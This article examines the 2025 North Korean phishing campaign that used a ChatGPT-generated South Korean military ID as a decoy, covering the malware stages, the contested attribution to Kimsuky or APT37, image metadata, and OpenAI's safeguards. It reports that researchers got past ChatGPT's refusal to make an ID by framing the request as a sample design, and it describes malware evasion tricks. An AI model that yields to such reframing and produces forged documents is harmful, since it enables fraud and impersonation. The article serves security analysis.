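# Kimsuky's use of ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military ID in 2025

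## The July 2025 phishing attack and its targets

On 17 July 2025 the South Korean security company Genians detected an email that posed as official business from a defence institution in the same country. The sender asked the recipient to review a draft identity card for military employees, and a link in the message led to malware. Genians attributed the attack to Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and concluded that the attackers had made the picture of the card with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Its findings appeared two months later, under the date 15 September, in Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025). (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a patient and usually state-backed intruder.)

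Some accounts, including *Incident 1208* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, date publication a day earlier. Time zones probably explain the difference. *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg story on Fortune's website, is timestamped 4:19 p.m. US Eastern time on Sunday, when it was already Monday the 15th in Seoul.

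Security researchers call an email like this spear-phishing, a deceptive message written to make a particular person or organisation open a file or follow a link. Ordinary phishing goes out to thousands of people and relies on a few of them being careless, while a spear-phisher writes something the chosen recipient might expect to receive. The pretext is called the lure. Here it was a request to look over a draft, and the attackers had put the recipient's real name in the name of the file behind the link. A decoy is a harmless-looking file that the victim sees while malware runs in the background, so that the email seems to have delivered what it promised.

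The ID card picture was a decoy, downloaded only after the recipient had opened a malicious shortcut file. According to Genians, the link in the email delivered a compressed archive containing the shortcut, a small Windows file that runs a command when someone opens it. That command downloaded the picture and a malicious script, so the picture could reassure a victim but came too late to persuade anyone to click. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Forged Military IDs Used in North Korean Phishing Attack* and The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* both incorrectly described the image as an attachment to the email.

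### Who Kimsuky is

The fullest official description of Kimsuky is *North Korean Advanced Persistent Threat Focus*, a joint advisory issued in October 2020 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and a unit of Cyber Command. The agencies judged that Kimsuky had most likely operated since 2012 and that the North Korean regime most likely tasked it with gathering intelligence around the world. It sought information about foreign policy and national security on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy and sanctions, and usually targeted think tanks, individual experts and South Korean government bodies. The agencies saw no sign that the group had destroyed computers while taking data from them, and inferred that it wanted information and had little interest in disruption.

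The US Treasury sanctioned Kimsuky in 2023 for this intelligence work. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the group answers to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency that was already under US and UN sanctions.

Kimsuky has many names because security companies each label the groups they track. MITRE ATT&CK's *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in a widely used reference work on hacking groups, lists APT43, Emerald Sleet, Velvet Chollima and several more. It also warns that definitions of North Korean groups overlap considerably, and that some researchers group all North Korean state hacking under the name Lazarus Group. "Kimsuky" is best read as a label for activity that analysts have grouped together, since outsiders have no membership list to check it against.

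The group's typical approach is patient and rather polite. In one case from the 2020 advisory, its operators posed as South Korean reporters and exchanged several harmless emails with an expert about a television interview. Once the expert agreed, they sent an infected document, then cancelled as the date drew near. The method had hardly changed by January 2025. Genians' *Analysis of the threat case of kimsuky group using 'ClickFix' tactic* describes an attacker who posed as the East Asia correspondent of a Swiss newspaper, arranged an interview with a South Korean specialist in diplomacy and security over several messages, and only then sent a malicious "questionnaire". The FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026) lists four more approaches from May and June 2025, in which the senders posed as a foreign adviser, an embassy employee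 and a think tank employee, and invited staff at a strategic advisory firm to a conference that did not exist.

The ID card email looks a little unusual compared with Kimsuky's earlier attacks because it appealed to administrative routine, whereas the group more often flatters experts by asking for their opinions. The defence theme was not new, though. Genians had already found a fake website advertising defence research jobs, which it attributed to Kimsuky.

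The current English text of the primary source, Genians' September report, attributes the July attack to "the state-sponsored threat group" without naming it. The AI Incident Database preserved an earlier version of the sentence that named "the Kimsuky group". A translation of the Japanese edition, *AI Deepfake-Based Forgery of South Korean Military Official ID Cards* (2025), also includes the name. The change does not look like a retraction, since Genians has continued to name Kimsuky in later reports on other attacks.

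### Three cases in June and July

Genians presented the ID card email as the third of three related cases.

| Date (2025) | Pretext | Target, as Genians described it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Security alert from a South Korean web portal's email service | Mainly researchers in North Korean studies, North Korean human rights activists and journalists |
| 17 June | A document in the format of Hancom, the Korean office software | One individual, not identified |
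| July (detected on the 17th) | Request to review a draft ID card for military employees | No profession or employer given; the sender posed as a defence institution |

The alerts of 2 June used a trick called ClickFix, which uses a fake security or error message to get the user to run a malicious command. Recipients who followed the link saw what looked like a portal's security page, with a checkbox to prove they were human. Ticking it opened a popup with instructions to paste and run a command that downloaded malware. Portals are a natural disguise in South Korea because many people there have their email with one. The 2020 advisory's list of Kimsuky's web domains includes many imitations of Naver and Daum, the two best-known portals. Alongside these alerts, Genians found simpler emails meant to steal passwords, some of which announced a new AI feature that would manage the user's inbox.

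The 17 June attack was narrower. The target regularly received Hancom documents from an acquaintance, and the attackers sent an email that appeared to contain another. The recipient opened it without much suspicion. It contained the same script as the alerts two weeks earlier and pointed to the same command server (a computer from which attackers send malware and instructions).

Genians detected the ID card email on July 17 but did not say when it was sent. The company's analysts found the same malware in this attack as in the June alerts, which is the main reason they discussed the cases together.

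### Who received the ID card email

Many newspaper readers saw these cases reported as one. Lee listed journalists, researchers and human rights activists as targets of "this latest cybercrime spree" and immediately described the sender's military-looking address, as though all of them had received the ID card email. South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT deepfakes military IDs for North Korean hackers, researchers find* contained the same passage. Infosecurity Magazine named the same three groups as the primary targets of both the June and July attacks. The Defense Post's *N. Korean Hackers Use ChatGPT to Launch Deepfake ID Phishing Attack* described the campaign as aimed at "military agencies and civil society groups".

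Genians' original report supports a narrower reading. It mentions researchers, activists and journalists once, in its account of the 2 June alerts, and adds that those attacks mainly concerned people doing North Korea-related work in the private sector. Its account of the ID card email has no such list, and the same is true of the Japanese edition. Of the newspapers, The Korea Daily came closest to Genians' account by treating the researchers and journalists as a separate set of targets, but it dated the emails they received to July instead of June.

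The three cases share malware and servers, and Genians wrote that the July attack built on the ClickFix tactic of June. If one operator ran all three, they can fairly be called a single campaign with several kinds of target. That would not show that every kind of target received the same email, and Genians published nothing that identifies a journalist or an activist as a recipient of the request to review a military ID card.

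Genians described the defence-related institution that the attackers impersonated, but its English text does not state where the recipient worked. TechRadar's *North Korean hackers generate fake South Korean military ID using ChatGPT* applied the phrase "South Korean defense-related institution" to the victim, although Genians had used it for the impersonated body. Korean reporters also placed the recipients inside the military. Hwang (2025) wrote in the Korea Herald story *North Korean hackers used AI to target South Korean military* that the emails went to "undisclosed military agencies", and The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* described an attempt on "a military-related organization".

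They are probably right, since a request to check a draft card for military employees makes most sense to somebody who works for the military or handles its paperwork. But that conclusion rests on the emails' pretext and on press accounts, while the list of targets in June comes from the company that examined the emails. The press accounts also contain at least one mistake, as Hwang credited the AI company Anthropic with an observation about Kimsuky's AI-themed emails that appears in the report as Genians' own.

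### The sender's address

Accounts of the sender's address differ in the order of two letters. Lee reported that it ended in .mil.kr, as South Korean defence websites do, and called it an impersonation. The South China Morning Post's copy has the same ending. Claims Journal (2025) printed a later version of the same Bloomberg story, in which the sentence is identical except that the address ends in .mli.kr.

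The different spellings of the domain most likely come from an error that was later corrected. Bloomberg's *North Korean Hackers Used ChatGPT to Help Forge Deepfake ID* (2025) has a "(1)" after its headline, which the agency uses to mark updated stories, and its timestamp is about four hours later than that of the version on Fortune's site. The Korea Herald and The Korea Daily both give the look-alike spelling, which also fits Genians' statement that the attackers designed the address to "closely mimic" the official domain. An address ending in .mil.kr would have raised the more alarming possibility that the attackers had broken into a military mail system, though they could also have forged it. A look-alike address requires no such access, and an attentive reader can spot it.

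Under "Sender", Genians itself listed a machine at Cafe24, a South Korean web-hosting company, with a South Korean internet address. This does not conflict with .mli.kr, because the sender can write almost anything in the address that the recipient sees, regardless of which server transmits the message. For the June alerts, Genians printed complete email addresses, which openly used Cafe24 domains. For July, it gave only the machine's name, which the translated Japanese edition labels "Originating from" instead of "Sender".

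Newspapers are still the source for the exact spelling, since none of the twelve domains that Genians published to help defenders recognise the attacks ends in .mli.kr. A server's location in South Korea is also little evidence of where its user was. According to MITRE ATT&CK, Kimsuky has paid for hosting with cryptocurrency and prepaid cards, and the 2020 advisory describes it using hosting accounts stolen from people outside its usual targets. Genians did not report how the attackers obtained this server.

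### Recipients and victims

Genians has not named the defence institution or said how many people received the email. Press accounts differ on the number of targets, with Bloomberg referring to "a target" and the Korea Herald to "agencies". The file name included the recipient's name, so the attackers tailored at least one copy of the email. Genians' list of suspicious domains includes two French ones besides the French site that delivered the archive. These might point to further messages, but Genians did not connect either of them to a particular email.

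Whether the ID card email led to a breach is also unknown. Claims Journal repeated Bloomberg's line that it "wasn't immediately clear" how many victims the attackers had breached, which seems to assume there were some. Genians said the malware made it possible to steal internal data and control the machine remotely, but reported no actual theft. The closest to a confirmed victim in its account is the person who opened the false Hancom document on 17 June. However, a ClickFix attack normally also needs the user to run a command, and Genians did not record whether that happened. The AI Incident Database lists South Korean defence personnel and the South Korean government among the parties harmed only under the heading "Alleged", and the reports it collected are Genians' own and press coverage of them.

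## How the malware worked and why it was attributed to Kimsuky

Genians' analysts took the malware from the ID card email apart and published what each stage would do on a recipient's computer.

### From the link to the final program

The ZIP archive behind the link had a Korean title meaning "Government ID draft", followed by the recipient's name, and the shortcut file inside had the same title. Windows normally hides the ending of a shortcut's name, so the recipient would have seen something that looked like the promised draft. The email linked to the archive, so mail filters had no attached file to scan.

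Opening the shortcut ran a command that the attackers had scrambled. According to Genians, the command stored a jumbled string of 48 letters and digits, then picked characters out of it by position. The eighth character was p, the eighteenth o and the tenth w, and ten picks spelled "powershell", the name of a scripting tool built into Windows. The rest of the command was assembled the same way. Security software that searches files for suspicious words would not find them, because they did not exist until the command ran.

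The finished command used PowerShell to contact a command server in South Korea and download two files into the computer's temporary folder. These were the picture of the ID card and a batch file, which is a list of commands that Windows runs in order. The command then opened both, so the recipient saw the card while the batch file ran in the background.

The batch file hid its commands with the same letter-picking method and waited seven seconds before contacting the server again. Security products often run a suspicious file for a short time in an isolated environment to see what it does, and Genians described the pause as a common way to outlast such a check, though seven seconds would outlast only a very short one. The script then downloaded a compressed package, unpacked it and added an entry to the Windows Task Scheduler, which starts programs at set times. The entry's name imitated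 an automatic update for Hancom Office, which few people would question on a South Korean office computer. The entry started a program called HncUpdateTray.exe every seven minutes to keep the malware running after the first scripts had finished.

That program was AutoIt, a legitimate tool for automating tasks in Windows, under a false name. A virus scan of the program alone would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions were in a second file that AutoIt loaded. The attackers had encrypted the text in that file with a variant of the Vigenère cipher, a centuries-old method that shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating key.

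Once decoded, the instructions sent the computer's name to the command server and waited for a reply. According to Genians, the attackers used the names to tell infected machines apart and chose further targets through reconnaissance. They could then install another batch file that let them steal data and control the machine remotely. Because this file came last, they could presumably decide what to do with each victim after seeing whose computer they had reached.

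### Where the ID image came in

The request itself, the imitated military address, or the recipient's own name in the title must have persuaded them to open the shortcut, because the picture arrived only after the shortcut had run. The forged card was useful afterwards because it gave the recipient less reason to call the IT department, as they might well have done if they had clicked on the draft and seen nothing.

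Genians gave this order of events twice, in its analysis of the malware and in its account of how its own security product displays the attack. It also published a screenshot of the email and listed the sender, the link and the downloaded archive alongside it, but didn't mention a picture in the message. If the body of the email included a copy of the card, the account would change considerably, because recipients could have seen the card before deciding what to do.

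The Bloomberg story that Fortune (2025) carried correctly reported that the email linked to malware "instead of including a real image". The Korea Times described the malicious code as attached to the email, perhaps because Genians had labelled the link "Attachment Link". Hackread's *Kimusky APT Using AI Deepfakes In New Phishing Campaign* reported that the ZIP file contained what looked like a draft ID, and the summary in the AI Incident Database likewise describes ZIP files "with forged IDs". Genians found only the shortcut in the ZIP file. If it had also contained an ID, a recipient could have inspected the card first and trusted the other file because of it. Hackread also placed the short delay before the download of the batch file, but the delay was one of that file's own commands.

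### What ties the attack to earlier ones

Attribution means judging who carried out an attack from code, servers, targets and past activity. The best evidence here connects the July email to the ClickFix alerts of 2 June. Both attacks used the same South Korean command server and installed AutoIt as HncUpdateTray.exe, with a script file of the same name. The same people, or people working closely together, very probably ran both, because one group can copy another's code but would seldom also have access to the same server within a few weeks.

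In its earlier report on ClickFix, Genians wrote only that the June alerts were "believed to be" Kimsuky's work, and described no feature of the attack that points to the group in particular. It had much more evidence in other cases. The command servers in two attacks, in January and March 2025, displayed the same version code, which Genians knew from BabyShark, a campaign it has long attributed to Kimsuky. The scripts in both attacks also used the same ten-digit number as padding to break up recognisable words.

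The language clues also came from other cases. A February 2025 email from a supposed police investigator used the North Korean spelling of "tomorrow", *raeil*, where a South Korean would write *naeil*. A fake defence jobs site used a North Korean term for the date of a posting. Such slips are good evidence that the writer is North Korean, but they cannot show which agency employs the writer. Genians reported none in the June email alerts. ClickFix does not identify Kimsuky either, since state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and Russia have all used it, according to research by the US security firm Proofpoint that Genians cited.

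Unusual label names also connect the ID card attack with one on 11 February 2025. Labels mark places in a batch file that the script can jump to, and a programmer can name them anything. The July file used "Start_juice" and "Eextract_juice". Genians found the same two labels, including the doubled E, in malware from an email that posed as a message from a South Korean institute for unification studies about an article submission. This email also delivered a ZIP archive containing a malicious shortcut. The batch file used the letter-picking method, waited ten seconds and then set up a scheduled task disguised as part of Microsoft's app store.

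After that, the two attacks differed. The February malware contacted a different server and used the programming language Python instead of AutoIt. The attackers had hidden the working code among many dummy comments so that the file looked like a harmless log.

Two programmers are very unlikely to have come up with "Eextract_juice" independently, so the scripts almost certainly have a common origin. The shared label is much weaker evidence of a shared operator, because teams can pass a toolkit to one another and the labels don't indicate which team wrote them.

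Genians' September report supported its attribution of these attacks to Kimsuky with a diagram and a general statement. According to the Japanese edition, many of the cases, including the ID card attack, correlated with indicators that the group had used before. Genians added that it was impractical to describe everything in the diagram, and the text does not identify which earlier Kimsuky server or file it used to link the attacks to the group. Outsiders have to trust the company's records, which consist largely of its own earlier attributions.

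The decoys fit Kimsuky, but anyone spying on South Korean specialists in defence or North Korea might choose similar subjects. Besides the ID card, Genians listed a report on inflation and exchange rates in North Korea and a National Assembly report on the martial law declared under President Yoon Suk-yeol. The malicious shortcut files also do little to distinguish Kimsuky from other groups, since Genians wrote in August 2026 that Kimsuky and another North Korean group, APT37, had both used them for a long time.

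### The case for APT37

In 2026 Genians attributed closely related attacks to APT37. Its 11 May report, *Python Backdoor Threat Analysis Following an AI Deepfake Impersonation Campaign*, described emails that used pretexts such as airline tickets, North Korea research events and messages from police and defence officials. The attribution matters because the two groups are tied to different parts of the North Korean state. Kimsuky answers to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, while Genians linked APT37 to the Ministry of State Security, citing the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks breaches of sanctions on North Korea.

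The company compared the new attacks with the ID card campaign. Both used the letter-picking method, a sender at Cafe24 and a site with a French domain, and the two French sites had the same IP address. Hosting companies often put many unrelated websites on one machine, so the shared address is limited evidence of a link. The published lists of file fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents and used to recognise exact copies, also overlap. Three of the twelve fingerprints that Genians published in September 2025 are among the eleven it published in May 2026, although neither list identifies the files.

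| | February 2025 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Article submission | Draft military ID card | Message from a police official |
| Batch file | Inside the shortcut | Downloaded with the decoy | Downloaded with the decoy |
| Scheduled task disguised as | Microsoft app store | Hancom Office update | Microsoft music library |
| Malicious code ran on | Python | AutoIt | Python |
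| Group, according to Genians | Kimsuky, by implication | Kimsuky | APT37 |

Nobody outside Genians seems to have published an analysis of the July files, and the press accounts repeat the company's own. The closest to an outside check concerns the February attack, and it points to APT37. According to Genians, the South Korean security company Hauri published a study of APT37 in March 2025. The study described shortcut files that created a batch file called "_ms3360.bat", hid their commands by the letter-picking method and then fetched Python code buried in dummy comments. The February shortcut contained a batch file with the same name. Hauri had therefore attributed very similar malware to APT37 six months before Genians used the February attack to help explain a campaign it attributed to Kimsuky.

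Genians also had evidence for APT37 that did not depend on the ID card case. An account named "Lailey" last saved a decoy document from April 2026, and the same name appeared in malicious files from attacks in 2022. The attackers also controlled a hacked server in 2026 with the same type of script they had used in 2022. This evidence is more specific than anything Genians published to link the July 2025 email to Kimsuky, although the attribution of the 2022 attacks also comes largely from Genians.

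A follow-up report in June 2026 still attributed the activity to APT37. Genians cited, among other reasons, the use of pCloud, a commercial storage service, as a backup channel for controlling infected machines, which it called a recurring trait of the group. Malware from the server behind the February 2025 attack had also contacted pCloud. However, the use of pCloud does not distinguish APT37 from Kimsuky very well. Genians reported that the person who posed as a Swiss journalist in January 2025, whom it identified as Kimsuky, had delivered the infected questionnaire through pCloud.

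Genians has not said outright that APT37 sent the ID card email. But in May 2026 it found "a high degree of continuity" between new attacks and its earlier cases, and called the new attacks an extension of activity linked to APT37. This is hard to reconcile with Kimsuky having run the earlier campaign alone. The two groups may share tools or staff. Genians raised this possibility itself, noting that North Korean agencies can reorganise, reassign people and cooperate, so an attribution based only on malware or servers may be wrong. The published evidence makes a North Korean operator likely but does not establish whether it was Kimsuky, so the attribution is less certain than it appeared in the headlines of September 2025.

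### A change of wording

By July 2026, Genians had removed Kimsuky's name from the English page of its September report without changing the page's date. The passage on attribution now attributes the indicators to an unnamed group instead of Kimsuky. All three copies of the report listed in the AI Incident Database still name Kimsuky.

The company's page gives no reason or date for the edit. Genians (2025) also linked the attackers to Kimsuky in a press release of 16 September, and the name was still there in August 2026.

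## The evidence that ChatGPT made the ID image despite its refusals

Genians had better evidence for how the attackers made the picture than for who they were. Its analysts read the image file's metadata, ran the picture through a commercial deepfake detector and tried ChatGPT themselves. Only the metadata points specifically to ChatGPT.

### The file's metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file about how, when or with what program it was made. Genians wrote that the ID card picture's metadata confirmed ChatGPT had generated it, and published a partly masked screenshot of the data. Genians did not say what kind of metadata it was, and some kinds are much easier to fake than others.

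Any image file can contain plain text fields that name a program, and anyone can rewrite them with free software. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published in March with ChatGPT's new image generator, said that every image would also carry C2PA metadata, which is harder to fake. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. OpenAI had used it since 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata to increase transparency*, an article about an earlier image model, the metadata showed whether a picture was made in ChatGPT or by a developer using OpenAI's programming interface (API). If that was still true in July 2025, Genians could have used a C2PA record to tell that the picture came from ChatGPT rather than the API.

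OpenAI cryptographically signs its C2PA records with a secret key, and each signed record includes a fingerprint of the image. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record or moved it to a different picture. A forger could write a record that mentions ChatGPT, but could not make it pass as signed by OpenAI. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the example of a successful check lists the record's status as "trusted" and the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". Genians did not report whether it had checked a signature.

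Removing the metadata is easy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that people can strip it, and that uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy it by accident. The ID card picture went straight from the attackers' server to the recipient's computer, so no social media site or messaging app could have removed the metadata. The attackers apparently didn't remove it either, although taking a screenshot would have been enough. Carelessness is a more plausible explanation than the attackers planting false metadata to make their forgery look like ChatGPT's work, because it is hard to see what they would have gained from that.

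Even a valid signature would show only that the image came from OpenAI's tools, not who made it or why, according to OpenAI's help page on these records. ChatGPT can also edit pictures that users upload, so the name in the metadata does not show how much of the card the model drew. Genians judged that the attackers had crafted the image to resemble pictures publicly available on the internet. TechRadar reported that the headshot itself was publicly available.

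OpenAI could probably have confirmed the image's origin, since by March 2025 it already had internal tools for recognising images it had generated, but Genians' report doesn't mention any confirmation. In May 2026, OpenAI released a public checking tool and an invisible watermark called SynthID, which can remain detectable in a screenshot. The July 2025 image predates the watermark, but anyone with the original file could still use the tool to check for a C2PA record.

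### The 98% score

Genians also submitted the picture to TruthScan, a deepfake-detection service, and reported that it returned a 98% probability of a deepfake. In its press release, Genians described this as confirmation that AI had generated the image.

A detector's score reflects how closely a picture resembles the AI-made images the detector learned to recognise. It is not the probability that the picture is fake, which also depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how common AI-made images are among the pictures it checks.

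Suppose a hypothetical detector checks 1,000 images, 100 of which are AI-made. It catches 90% of the AI-made images (90) and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 real ones (45). Only about 67% of the 135 flagged images are AI-made, even though the detector classified almost 95% of all the images correctly.

In 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, reported that AI-image detectors had wrongly flagged real photographs as AI-generated. The detectors' makers told NewsGuard that low image quality, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur could all cause such errors.

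The metadata raises the figure because a file labelled as ChatGPT's work is more likely to be AI-made even before the detector checks it. If 90% of images with such a label were AI-made, which is again an invented number, the same detector would correctly flag 810 out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 5, so a flagged image would be AI-made more than 99% of the time. Most of that confidence comes from the label. The calculation also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the metadata. If TruthScan's software reads the metadata too, its score partly repeats evidence that Genians already had.

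The score also does little to identify the tool. Nobody suspected that the card was genuine, so the realistic alternatives to ChatGPT were another image model or a person using Photoshop. A high score makes Photoshop alone less likely, but it doesn't show whether the image came from ChatGPT or another model.

### Genians' own trial of ChatGPT

The refusal in the headlines happened to Genians' researchers, who, according to Lee, experimented with ChatGPT while investigating the card. ChatGPT refused when they asked it to create an ID, and they got past the restriction by changing the request. Genians explained in its report that the model refuses because copying a military employee's ID is illegal. But it may comply if the user presents the task as a mock-up or sample design for a legitimate purpose.

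This trial is evidence that ChatGPT's restriction had a gap, but the size of the gap is unclear because Genians did not publish how many times it tried, which version of the model it used or how often each kind of request succeeded. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a few refusals would not prove that a plain request always failed.

Genians then concluded that the attackers' picture also came from a sample-design request. This was an inference, because Genians had the picture but had not seen the conversation that produced it. Some journalists made the uncertainty clear. Hwang quoted Genians as saying that the attackers "probably persuaded" the AI with such a request, and The Korea Times wrote that they "appear to have bypassed" the restrictions.

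Others reported the inference as an observed fact:

- Genians' own press release stated that the attackers had bypassed the restrictions by "jailbreak", meaning a request worded to make a model break its rules.
- A photo caption in the South China Morning Post said that ChatGPT had first refused the hackers, who then changed the prompt. The newspaper was running the same Bloomberg story in which Lee attributed those steps to the researchers.
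- TechRadar stated as fact that the hackers had tricked ChatGPT, and only further down wrote that they had "likely" asked for a sample design or mock-up.
- Infosecurity Magazine discussed the method under a heading about "prompt injection". That is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page.

ChatGPT may never have refused the attackers. Their email was about a draft card, so they needed a sample design and might well have asked for one first. They might also have tried several wordings, or uploaded a picture of a real card. OpenAI's records of the conversation, if it still has them, could show what happened.

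An earlier test suggests that getting ChatGPT to make the image might have taken little effort. For Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (April 2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a replica of a New Jersey driver's licence, and it refused. It also refused to make an ID card for a resident of the state, but offered to make a generic template with a fictional name. The reporter accepted, though the result was not very believable. TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence* describes a similar experience with other documents. ChatGPT objected to the stated purpose rather than to the image, and then suggested other ways to describe the request.

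### Why the rule is hard to enforce

The same picture can be a legitimate mock-up or a forgery, depending on what its owner does with it afterwards. A company bidding to print ID cards needs a realistic sample, and a film crew or somebody training security guards might need one too. ChatGPT has no access to information about how the owner later uses the picture.

In March 2025 OpenAI described three layers of protection for its image generator. The chat model could refuse the request, other software could block the prompt before the generator produced anything, and a further check could block the finished image. All three work only from the request and the pictures involved, so they cannot examine the phishing email in which the picture is later used.

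Stricter refusals also block more acceptable requests. OpenAI tested the system on conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round its safeguards. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other two layers cut the rate of output that broke its policies from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of refusals of acceptable requests from about 6% to 14%. OpenAI has also defended some fake documents. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* quotes a spokesperson who suggested that fake receipts could help to teach people about money.

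OpenAI's general rules concern how its services are used more than what an image looks like. The version in force in July 2025 dated from that January, when OpenAI revised it to clarify what the law already prohibited. By early October, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and has the same phrase. It also prohibits illicit activities and attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards, but does not mention identity documents. By this standard, using the card to impersonate a defence institution broke the rules whatever the attackers had told ChatGPT.

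OpenAI's published safety tests don't single out identity documents either. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports the results of prompts OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models, about 1.1% of these prompts led to a forbidden image reaching the user. The rate was highest, at about 2.9%, in a broad category called "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", where a forged ID would presumably belong. These figures are hard to apply to forged documents because an image counts as a failure only if OpenAI's policy forbids it, and a fake licence presented as a sample might count as safe.

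### What image models can forge

OpenAI's 2025 models were mediocre at copying ID cards. *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper about generating artificial IDs to test verification systems, gave GPT-4o and GPT-Image-1 a sample card to imitate with fictional personal details. GPT-4o did not fully preserve the card's layout. GPT-Image-1 did better and replaced all the personal details, but both models got the size and style of the lettering wrong.

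Such errors matter less to a casual viewer. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, showed IDs made with ChatGPT in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) and judged that they could fool an untrained eye. It added that fraudsters had been able to make similar pictures for years with Photoshop and online templates. The attackers therefore did not need AI to make a plausible card, though it probably saved them time.

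The models have since improved. For The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter used ChatGPT Images 2.0, released that April, to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including fake IDs and passports. One was a driver's licence made by editing a sample from the Washington, D.C. licensing office's website. The reporter thought it might fool a hotel receptionist who accepted a photo of an ID, but hoped it would not get past airport security. OpenAI replied that it wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies. It had used the same phrase in a statement to Axios a year earlier.

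OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports much better results for that model. In a test of 3,112 hostile prompts, the standard version produced 685 forbidden images, and the filters missed 27 of them. The Atlantic's reporter was not measuring a failure rate, so both results can be right, but users could clearly still get many forged documents past the filters.

The broadest test comes from AI or Not, a company that sells AI-image detectors. For *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), its staff tried 75 times with 16 image models and got some kind of ID picture 69 times. Only five models, including ChatGPT Images 2.0, produced pictures without noticeable defects. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reported that most of the models could make realistic IDs, but this confuses the number of models that produced an ID with the number that produced a good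 one. AI or Not also found that ChatGPT's consumer version refused some requests that the same model fulfilled through the API.

AI or Not did not test the pictures against checks that an official might make, such as reading a passport's chip, which a picture lacks, or looking up the document in the issuer's database, where a made-up number should not appear. Real cards also have physical features that a picture can only imitate, such as special plastics, laser engraving and inks that glitter as the light changes, which Vinogradov (2026) lists in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*. Vinogradov examined output from several image models and concluded that they could copy the surface look of a document but not the details that a forensic examiner would check. The sample was too small to give a failure rate. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey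 of research on forged IDs, describes typical flaws in AI-edited cards, including mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and unfinished backgrounds.

Most people would miss many of these flaws. Vinogradov points out that we look at faces all day but seldom study documents closely, so a mediocre fake document is harder to spot than a mediocre fake face. The July picture could be even less convincing, since it only had to look plausible on a screen for a moment while the malware ran. A recipient who noticed a mistake might still not have suspected a fake, because the email had asked them to review a draft.

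## Responses, and Kimsuky's later use of AI

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the forged card in September 2025, but the request came outside normal working hours, according to the South China Morning Post's copy of the story. OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the image since. The closest thing to a response is two sets of account bans, one five months before Genians detected the email and one a few weeks after Genians published its findings.

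### OpenAI's bans

OpenAI's February case study, *Cyber threat actors* (2025), describes accounts that the company banned after a tip from an industry partner. Some of the users worked in ways consistent with Kimsuky, and others may have belonged to APT38, another North Korean group. They asked ChatGPT to debug code, help them break into computers through Windows' remote desktop feature, and write phishing emails. ChatGPT refused some requests, and OpenAI judged that its other answers offered nothing novel. If Kimsuky did make the ID card picture that summer, the ban did not keep the group off ChatGPT for long.

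In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a cluster of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), they wanted code for stealing passwords saved in browsers, imitations of reCAPTCHA (Google's test for telling people from bots), and draft emails that looked like messages from government bodies or financial companies. Each account seemed to be used for only one task, such as converting a Chrome extension for Apple's Safari browser.

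OpenAI wrote that it could not independently determine who the users were. Its evidence overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions, and the users' language, working hours and interests were consistent with those of North Korean hackers. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware Trellix described, or that the users had gained any novel capability.

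The case study does not mention the ID card image. Two details resemble Genians' account of the 2025 attacks. The users made reCAPTCHA clones, much like the fake security check in the June alerts, and experimented with the storage service pCloud. But fake reCAPTCHA pages are common and anyone can open a pCloud account, so these similarities are weak evidence of a link. A shared server or email address would be much better evidence, but OpenAI gave its technical indicators to partners and did not include them in the case study.

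The activity on the accounts looks more like a later campaign. Their users practised fetching raw files from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and handling the access tokens that unlock private files there. Malware that Genians attributed to Kimsuky in 2026 fetched its files the same way.

### South Korean and US authorities

South Korea's government and armed forces do not appear to have commented publicly on the ID card email. The US description of Kimsuky quoted in press coverage comes from the October 2020 advisory, which predates this case. Genians quoted a warning from South Korea's foreign ministry, but it was about North Korean IT workers who get jobs abroad under false identities. Anthropic's August 2025 report, which Genians also cited, covered the same job fraud.

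The South Korean government acted on AI-assisted hacking in general in May 2026. According to the OECD's *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), the National Security Office met several ministries and set up a team of technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate rapid responses. Such a team would have had little to do in the ID card case, because the known steps of that attack depended only on a recipient opening a file, not on a software flaw.

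### Genians' advice

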